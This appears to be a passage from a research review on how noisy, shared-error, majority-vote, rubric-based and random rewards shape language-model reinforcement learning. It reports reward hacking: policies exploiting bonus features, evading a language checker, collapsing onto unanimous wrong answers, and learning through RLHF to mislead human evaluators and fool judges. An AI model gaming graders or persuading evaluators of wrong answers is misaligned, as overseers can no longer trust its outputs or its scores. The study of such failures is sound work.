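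Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found similar delays on open-ended tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B with an AI judge and, in each run, added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise for the model's own answer. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the model to find.

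Within each dataset, exploitation began earlier for features more closely associated with good answers at the start of training. This fits the finding that training amplifies behaviors with a positive conditional advantage. On the instruction-following dataset, self-praise was the feature least associated with good answers and the last to be exploited, but it left the policy with the lowest score, at 23.7%, compared with 31.7% before training and 33.3% after training without a bonus.

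**False rejections the policy can avoid.** A false rejection doesn't reward wrong answers, so the policy usually only has to find another way to present correct ones. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a checker that rejected every answer in English. Nearly all correct answers failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then learned the arithmetic and recovered most of the lost accuracy, but they had picked up undesirable habits.

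Such detours can also interact with other errors. In one scenario, the same checker accepted wrong answers that contained "Certainly" and were not in English. Qwen's switch to Chinese kept it from using that word, and its training was merely slow. OLMo kept using English words and collapsed completely.

**Errors tied to the prompt alone.** If a checker rejects every answer to a class of problems, or accepts every answer, all the answers in a group get equal rewards and produce no update. The policy therefore cannot learn to exploit the error, but it also learns nothing about those problems except what it picks up on other prompts. Egashira and colleagues note that training on a domain where the checker rejects everything can do no more than plateau.

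A wrong answer key differs from errors of this kind because its effect also depends on the answer. The checker accepts one particular wrong answer and rejects the correct one. If the policy almost never gives the answer in the key, it gets almost no reward and the prompt is only wasted. If the key contains a mistake the policy often makes, J on that prompt is negative and training reinforces the mistake. According to Gupta and Joshi, keys made from a model's own mistakes lower accuracy gradually as their share of the training data grows. The policy can't select the prompts with bad keys, so the damage spreads to other prompts only to the extent that the mistakes have something in common.

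## What policies learned from graders that share their mistakes

A planted trigger such as "python" is unrelated to the problem being solved, but real graders are more likely to err where the policy errs. An answer key may contain a mistake that a similar model made, a judge model may have trained on much of the same text as the policy, and some methods have the policy grade its own answers. The grader then tends to accept the wrong answers that the policy already tends to give.

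### Wrong answer keys taken from the policy's own answers

When an answer key lists one of the policy's common mistakes as the correct answer, J on that problem is negative (−0.3 if the mistake makes up 30% of the policy's wrong answers), and training should make the policy worse at that problem. J on that problem doesn't determine how much worse the policy gets at other problems.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They started from a dataset that other researchers had built from the same model's wrong answers to mathematics problems, and first checked whether those answers were wrong. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and in other cases the automatic comparison had failed to match equal expressions. Zhu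 and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, then used a rule-based checker and a GPT-5 judge to find and remove supposedly wrong answers that matched one of them. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. They inspected 100 of the judge's final verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

The researchers then trained the model with GRPO, using groups of 16 responses and no KL penalty. After three passes through the data, the policy trained on wrong keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, 10.0 points lower on problems from AIME, a harder competition, and 8.5 points lower on AMC, an easier one. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. Even 10% wrong keys caused an average loss of 1.5 points, and the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, reaching 9.8 points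 at 100%.

The policy also solved a narrower range of problems. It still beat the untrained model on the first attempt, but with several attempts per problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's. By contrast, training on correct keys increased the number of problems the model could solve at least once.

Zhu and Kang call the mechanism a "confirmation bias loop". The wrong answer keys came from the model, so it already gave those answers fairly often and could earn rewards without learning anything new. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys. Its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over continuations, was 9% lower on average. Its answers to AIME problems shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932.

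In the experiments with planted triggers, rewarding a common phrase such as "reason step by" led to collapse, but with graders that share their mistakes, first-attempt accuracy stayed above the untrained model's. This is probably because the phrase earned a reward on every problem, whereas a particular wrong number earns one on a single problem. The only things the policy can carry over to other problems are general habits, such as shorter reasoning or settling early on one approach.

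Answer keys filled with random numbers did even more damage. The policy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, although Zhu and Kang stopped those runs after two passes. The policy almost never matches a random key, but the few matches are lucky guesses, and GRPO gives a lone accepted answer a very large advantage. Training may therefore have reinforced guessing, though the experiment did not test this.

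Mistakes by human annotators also made models less accurate. BIRD is a dataset of questions paired with the database queries that answer them. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372, or 62%. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on both versions of the sample, and tested them on separate questions whose errors another group had fixed. The models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. Zhu and Kang did not measure how often the models made the same mistakes as the annotators, so this result shows the harm from ordinary bad labels but is weaker evidence about graders and policies that share mistakes.

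Neither experiment separated hard training prompts from easy ones. The loss was slightly larger on AIME than on the other mathematics tests, but that comparison concerns the difficulty of the test problems, not the training prompts.

### Why some models tolerate wrong keys

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found some models much more tolerant of wrong answer keys. For each problem they wanted to corrupt, they sampled 96 answers and used the most common wrong one as the key, since the policy was most likely to match it. The training sets had up to 2,048 problems. With up to 30% wrong keys, most models did about as well as with correct ones. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong keys. Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did clearly worse at 50% and above.

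Another of their experiments helps to explain the difference. Training on eight problems with correct keys raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score by 29.7 points, and training on 2,048 problems gave no clear advantage at that stage. When 70% of 2,048 keys are wrong, about 614 are still correct, far more than eight. Llama-3.2-3B needed at least 512 problems to make meaningful progress. With half the 2,048 keys wrong, it still had 1,024 correct ones, so its poor results probably reflect harm from the wrong keys as well as the loss of correct ones.

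Llama's reward on the training problems rose almost equally fast regardless of what share of the answer keys were wrong. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorizing answers. They had another language model judge whether the written reasoning supported the final answer, a property they call *faithfulness*. On mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did. Llama's answers were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain its failure.

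To test whether earlier training could help, Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on solutions to 43,500 problems with the reasoning written out. When 70% of the answer keys were wrong, this version improved more than any other. Neither the standard instruction-tuned Llama nor a version trained on the written-out reasoning without the extra mathematical text improved. The earlier training made the model's reasoning more faithful but also taught it a great deal of mathematics, so the comparison can't show that greater faithfulness caused the improvement.

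The training sets left out problems that the model had solved in none or all of 16 attempts, and drew as evenly as possible from the remaining difficulty levels. The results are for that mixture, and the study doesn't cover prompts that the policy almost never solves.

### The policy's majority vote as the answer key

Some methods use no answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had the policy write 64 answers to each problem and took the most common final answer as the label. They gave answers that matched the label a reward of 1 and the rest 0. They trained on the test questions without showing the model the true answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

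At the start of training, only 37% of the labels on AIME were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. This is possible because a wrong label still gives the right reward, 0, to every wrong answer that differs from it. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". How often it happens depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. In the following example, the policy writes 64 answers, six of them correct, and the vote picks a wrong one in both cases:

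| | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 6 | 6 |
| Most common wrong answer | 9 | 45 |
| Other wrong answers | 49 | 13 |
| Rewards that are right | 77% | 20% |
| J | −0.16 | −0.78 |

The untrained model's mistakes on AIME were scattered. Its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

Reward accuracy, however, makes these labels look better than they are. Every reward is right where the label is right, so for the overall figure to be 92%, about 87% of the rewards must have been right on the problems with wrong labels. Those correct rewards were all rejections of wrong answers. Every answer that got a positive reward on these problems was wrong, and every correct answer was rejected, so J was zero or negative. If a policy never found the right answer and rarely repeated a wrong one, its rewards would be almost all accurate, but it would learn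 nothing useful from them.

The improvement must therefore have come mainly from the problems with correct labels, where the vote works as well as a perfect checker. What the policy learns there can carry over to other problems, and as it improves, so do its votes. In a run on AMC problems, a smaller model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote. Scattered mistakes also interfere with this process less than shared ones do. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when no wrong answer is much more common than the others, a new sample may produce a different label. The updates then partly cancel, whereas a shared mistake wins nearly every vote and its updates add up. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the majority is especially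 likely to reflect such a systematic error on complex reasoning tasks.

Zuo and colleagues did separate hard prompts from easy ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500 on its own:

| Level | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 45.4 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 43.2 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 40.0 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 26.2 |
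| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 16.8 |

The gains were much smaller on the hardest problems. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of relevant knowledge. But the untrained model did worse on level 1 than on level 3, which suggests it was failing easy problems for reasons other than mathematics. Before training, its level 1 answers averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. During training, the average fell to 624. Part of the gain on easy problems probably came from learning to give a short, complete answer.

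### How majority-vote training collapses

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that majority-vote training drives the policy toward whichever answer was most common at the start, provided that this answer keeps winning the vote. Let p₀ be the answer's initial probability and β the weight of a KL penalty that holds the policy near its state at the beginning of each round. If every round ran to completion, then after k rounds

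$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = e^{k/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

With β = 0.5, an answer that starts at 20% reaches 65% after one round and 93% after two, whether or not it is correct. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, so it takes longer.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, the majority vote worked as well as the true answer key or slightly better on three sets of competition problems. Later, the proxy reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Adjusting the training settings mostly changed when the decline began. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

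Rahman and colleagues saw an extreme version of this decline. Among their models, only the Qwen models with extra mathematical training improved under majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions, improved for a while and then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It gave 0 on other questions too, so every vote was unanimous and every answer earned the full reward. Unanimous groups produce no updates, so further training with this reward can't correct the policy.

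The damage can go unnoticed in average accuracy for some time. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models trained on their own votes lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%, while first-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose. This can happen when a policy becomes more consistent on problems it already solved often but loses correct answers it gave only occasionally, which include most of its correct answers to hard prompts.

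The size of the training set also affects stability. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems for the same 600 steps. With 32 or 128 problems, training stayed stable. With 512 or more, the proxy reward and the true reward drifted apart. They then trained on 32 problems where the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the training labels were correct, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

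He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those few problems but has little effect on its general behavior. That can explain why the model didn't collapse, but not why its scores rose, since almost none of the labels were ever correct. The gain must have had another source, and so must the gains that some models make from random rewards. The researchers did not otherwise sort their training problems by difficulty, but these 32 are close to the worst case for a majority vote. The result shows that confident mistakes on a few hard prompts do not necessarily ruin a model. The danger is greater when training covers thousands of prompts and the mistakes have something in common.

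A policy does not always repeat its mistakes when it grades its own answers. He and colleagues also had small Qwen models check their own solutions to an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution takes only a few sums, which is easier than searching for one. The share of correct rewards fell at around step 200, as the policy began to exploit its own checking, then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. Majority voting has no separate check, so when the policy's most common answer is wrong, the vote rewards it.

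### Human evaluators

People can share a policy's mistakes by finding the same wrong arguments convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which answers people prefer. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem.

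Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false-positive rate rose by 24.1 points on the reading questions and by 18.3 points on the programming problems. If they accepted correct answers as often as before, their J fell by 0.24 and 0.18. Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone, but training made answers that persuaded a hurried reader more common because they earned more reward. These figures cover all the questions in each task, so they do not show whether answers to the harder ones misled people more. The time limit made it hard to judge answers that a careful reader with more time might have assessed correctly.

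### Judges with a rubric

Developers increasingly use AI judges to grade open-ended work, often with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each prompt. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and gpt-oss-120b as a strong one in others. A panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the judges' verdicts but did not affect training.

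On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of the criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were wrong acceptances. In science, 19.8% of all its verdicts were wrong acceptances and 4.4% were wrong rejections.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers every 25 training steps. Among the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the previous comparison, they measured the share that all three panel members judged unmet. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise with the weak judge as the smaller policy.

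The medical policies' results on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, support the panel's verdicts. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. The weak policy's decline did not show in the weak judge's reward, which kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

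The judges repeatedly made three kinds of mistake. In 36% of 53,447 wrong acceptances, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar failure in medical tasks, which it calls "Vacuous Credit". In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right general topic, in place of the specific claim. Some judges also accept nearly empty answers, and Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with such judges have collapsed into giving them.

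The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The panel may therefore make some of them too. Its members agreed only moderately well with human experts, scoring about 80 out of 100 on a standard measure, and the count excludes any mistake that even one of them shared with the training judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. They also describe an experiment in which a policy trained with a reasoning judge learned to write answers that fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate it, and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

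A better judge can't make up for gaps in the rubric either. Mahmoud and colleagues had strong judges compare answers without the rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that on 78.4% of prompts, these judges preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the policy trained with the strong judge. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, and the trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The study did not compare hard prompts with easy ones, so it doesn't show whether the weak judge's mistakes were concentrated on the prompts that the policy found hardest.

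## Why random rewards sometimes raise test scores

A grader with J = 0 gives the policy no information about correctness, so in theory training on its rewards should not improve the policy on average. At least one widely used model improved anyway. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and rewarded each answer by coin flip. After 300 steps, its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

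### Five rewards and ten models

The researchers used GRPO with groups of 16 answers and no KL penalty, and changed only the reward. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Matching that answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
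| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any final answer in a box | 13.8 |

Some of the labels meant to be incorrect may have been correct, since Zhu and Kang found correct answers among labels of this kind. That would not explain the gains from coin-flip rewards, which don't depend on the answer. Training still raised scores by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was changed to 70%, 30% or even 0.1%.

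Most of the other nine models did not benefit from random rewards. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did, but only after about 100 steps. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly gained from every non-random reward, and the larger one, Qwen2.5-7B, also gained from random rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with random and incorrect rewards. The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, while correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

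### A habit that helped one model

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

To test whether code caused the higher accuracy, Shao and colleagues made models begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python," without further training. This alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. One OLMo model already wrote code in 98% of its answers and was less accurate with code than without it. Egashira and colleagues' "python" checker rewarded writing code, and it ruined the arithmetic of two models that could not use code well.

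Code is not the whole explanation. When the researchers rewarded answers that matched incorrect labels, but only if they didn't contain the word "python", the model gained as much on MATH-500 as it had without that restriction. The benefit of code also doesn't explain why random rewards would make code more common.

### How clipping could favor common habits

Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is clipping, which limits how far an update can move the policy. Their training program collected a batch of answers and then updated the policy eight times on that batch. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With A as the answer's advantage, the quantity that training maximizes for that token is

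$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where clip replaces any ρ below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ρ above 1.2 with 1.2. Under random rewards, this works as follows:

1. At the first update, every ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect. Later updates start from a policy that has already moved.
2. If the advantage is positive, the update pushes the token's probability up, but the push stops once ρ passes 1.2. If the advantage is negative, the update pushes it down and stops once ρ falls below 0.8.
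3. Between those limits, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average, because the advantages are random.
4. Above 1.2, only downward pushes remain, and below 0.8, only upward ones. On average, clipping therefore pulls a token back after a large move in either direction.
5. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to pass the upper limit, which is impossible. Nothing pulls it back when it rises, but clipping resists a fall below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 meets resistance as soon as it rises above 0.024.

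Over many updates, common tokens should therefore tend to become more common. If a model's common habits are good, its accuracy rises. In the experiments, average token probability and the use of code both rose in runs with clipping, and runs without clipping produced no reliable gain.

However, those comparisons are hard to interpret. Two of the three methods turned off clipping by making only one update per batch, so the policy got an eighth as many updates. The third removed clipping from the code, but its results varied widely between runs, and some runs reached high accuracy.

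Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment several times with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the training objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio is weaker evidence against an effect from clipping than it looks, because under random rewards the larger part averages out to zero, while a small push in a constant direction could build up over thousands of answers. The unclipped runs that improved are stronger evidence. They show that a model can improve without clipping, though clipping may contribute to some gains.

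The same runs are also evidence against the idea that random rewards help simply by lowering the entropy of a model's outputs. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases.

### Leaked test questions

Qwen's training data may have included the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the first 60% of each question and counting how often they completed the rest word for word.

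| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. The last two tests are newer than the model, which explains why it could not complete them.

If Qwen has memorized many answers, even random updates might make it more likely to give them. Wu and colleagues argue that clipping favors memorized answers once the model has learned the expected format, because those answers already have a high probability.

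To get test problems that could not have leaked into the model's earlier training data, the researchers generated arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards, which gave partial credit for close answers, steadily improved its scores. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve scores.

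In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization inside the model. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to it, but the full text of questions and answers became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. Qwen improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests it had learned to present its answers better.

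Part of the 21-point gain also comes from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around each question, sharply lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement only restored the accuracy the model had without the template. Chen and colleagues used a different prompt, and their Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at about 64% accuracy. Random rewards raised its accuracy to an average of 70% over six runs.

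Leakage alone is not enough to produce a gain. In the same study, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 66% to 74%, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had probably seen the test questions, rose only from 48% to 49%. Chen and colleagues conclude that leakage is not the cause, but their results don't rule it out, because they also report signs of leakage in both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1.

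### Why stronger models might lose less

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how much useful signal random rewards destroy. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct. Before any division by the standard deviation, a perfect grader would give the correct answers a total advantage of n(G − n)/G. Coin flips lose, on average, all of it:

$$E[\text{loss}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

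In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when eight answers are correct, 3 when 12 are correct and about 0.9 when 15 are correct. The loss is therefore smaller for a strong model, and so is the random variation in its training. This fits the smoother accuracy curves of the stronger models.

But the formula gives the same loss for four correct answers as for 12, so it does not favor strong models over very weak ones. It also leaves the correct answers with an average advantage of zero, whatever the model's strength. The argument can explain why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but not why they improve it.

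The effect of random rewards depended on how difficult the training problems were. When the researchers switched to past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated but improved little, while two stronger models still made early gains. A model that fails most of its training problems has fewer useful behaviors for random updates to amplify.

### The same answers at different checkpoints

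In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the training answers from the effect of the model trained on them. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data. Each version wrote a set of answers to generated arithmetic word problems. The researchers then trained both versions on both sets, with identical random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates.

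| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set, although both versions were rewarded for the same correct and incorrect answers, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. Memorized test answers are also an unlikely explanation because the problems were newly generated.

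In another experiment, the researchers replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. After training on these prompts with random rewards, another mid-training version improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. When the researchers also replaced the instruction with random tokens, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model could not have learned any answers from either set of prompts, so the instruction must have brought out behavior that some of the random updates then strengthened.

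Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can help a model use skills it already has but does not yet use reliably. They acknowledge that the change may be as shallow as a better way of producing answers. The effect appeared and disappeared during mid-training. Across 12 versions of the model from that stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. They describe which models can improve but don't identify why random updates improve them.

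Random updates can also strengthen bad habits. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained an OLMo 3 model on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and instruction-following scores fell by only two or three points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained on a similarly small set of mathematics prompts, but training it on 10,000 general chat prompts barely raised its MATH score and lowered its AMC score. The two sets differed in size as well as subject, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

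### Testing whether a grader's rewards carried information

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards has raised its MATH-500 score by 20 points, so the same gain with a near-chance grader does not show that the grader can recognize correct answers. A developer can check whether the grader helped by comparing the result with that of the same model trained on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but with random rewards.

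The random rewards should match the grader's acceptance rate, because that rate affects the size of the advantages. Shuffling the grader's verdicts within each group would give a closer match. Each group would keep the same number of accepted answers, but chance alone would determine which ones were accepted.

A grader can beat chance by checking only whether a response is complete. Suppose 20% of a policy's wrong responses have no final answer, and the grader rejects those and accepts everything else. This grader has J = 0.2 and a pairwise accuracy of 60% without judging any mathematics. Training with it can raise accuracy by teaching the policy to finish its responses, but so can training with a format-only baseline, such as a rule that checks for a box. Testing the untrained model with several prompts would also show how much of the gain only made up for a poor starting prompt.

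Shao and colleagues recommend both baselines and tests on several model families, because a behavior that helps Qwen may be absent or harmful in Llama and OLMo. Test questions written after the model's release, or newly generated ones, rule out memorized answers. The random-reward baseline is still needed, because OLMo-2 trained with random rewards improved even on newly generated problems.

Each reward also needs to be tested in several runs. For the version of OLMo-2 with the largest average gain, four of the eight random-reward runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The overall average implies that the other four averaged about 17% at most, close to the starting 13.5%. A single run with a near-chance grader could end up in either group by luck. Picking the run with the highest test score would make this problem worse, because test scores depend on the correct answers even if the rewards did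 not.

The random-reward baseline also matters when accuracy falls. If a model's accuracy drops from 86% to 32% with random rewards but only to 50% with a near-chance grader, the grader's rewards may have carried useful information even though training made the model worse.

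## Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

Very inaccurate graders train bad policies, but above a moderate level, accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to which grader will train the best policy. Researchers found this by training policies on graders of known accuracy. The result matters to developers who choose graders by benchmark accuracy, which makes sense only if more accurate graders train better policies. Measuring accuracy costs far less than testing a grader directly, which requires training one policy on its rewards and another on random rewards.

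### The first studies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, swapping the labels of the better and worse answers in a different share of each model's training pairs so that the models would differ. Nobody can write down the true reward for open-ended requests, so they used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as graders, which gave 90 pairings.

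For each pairing, they measured how often the grader agreed with the stand-in for the true reward on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in chat, code, mathematics and safety. They trained a policy on every reward model using proximal policy optimization (PPO) with no KL penalty, then divided the improvement from training on the grader by the improvement from training on the stand-in.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.61, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Graders of similar accuracy could still train policies of quite different quality. The correlation rose to 0.75 for *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy stays the same and the reward model only picks the best of several answers.

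These figures may be too high for reward models in general. The ten models shared a starting point and differed mainly in random label errors, whereas reward models from different developers also differ in systematic preferences. The 90 pairings also reuse the same ten models, so they provide much less information than 90 separate experiments would.

The correlation also depended on the test set. When Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the benchmark's prompts, accuracy predicted PPO results less well. Testing the graders on answers from the policy's own starting model, instead of RewardBench's mixture, barely changed the correlation (0.65 against 0.61). Using more answers per prompt strengthened it, even when the total number of answers or the labelling budget stayed the same.

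Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They compared reward models trained for different numbers of steps, and the result held for factuality (accuracies of 64% to 77%), relevance (49% to 69%) and completeness (44% to 70%).

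This is weak evidence that accuracy does harm. The researchers scored the policies with other reward models, which were 78%, 70% and 71% accurate on the same three qualities, about as accurate as the best of the models under test. Errors of that size could easily change which policy came first. The researchers also picked the best results from many combinations of reward model and training length, and a lucky result is more likely to come from one of the many moderately accurate models than from the single most accurate one.

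### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, published enough data to compare benchmark accuracy with the trained policy's performance in detail. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, a reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so chance is 25%. They trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on 17 reward models, using PPO with a KL weight of 0.05. For each reward model, they took the best checkpoint across various training settings and averaged its scores on nine tests of general ability.

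Twelve of the reward models matched the policy, meaning they started from Tulu models and were trained on preference data with prompts like those in the PPO runs. Of the other five, three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and two started from the same model as the policy but were trained only on Skywork, a different preference dataset. The table also gives each model's accuracy on the original RewardBench, where chance is 50%.

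| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 54.1 |
| Nine matched models | 49.8–68.5% | 76.2–85.9% | 59.5–60.7 |
| Weak matched model | 41.4% | 67.9% | 56.4 |
| Near-chance matched model | 22.1% | 54.2% | 54.2 |
| Below-chance matched model | 6.1% | 21.9% | 38.0 |
| Three from Llama Instruct | 69.5–72.6% | 88.6–89.3% | 54.5–56.4 |
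| Two with Skywork data only | 65.8–67.1% | 87.1–88.3% | 57.0–58.5 |

The three low-scoring matched reward models behaved much as the theory of random errors predicts. The model with 54.2% pairwise accuracy left the policy's score unchanged, while the one that ranked 78% of pairs incorrectly lowered it by 16 points. The model with 67.9% accuracy raised it by 2.3 points, compared with about six for the better models. Malik and colleagues got such low accuracies by deliberately training reward models on swapped preferences. They report only the best checkpoint, so their results would not show any later decline in the near-chance run.

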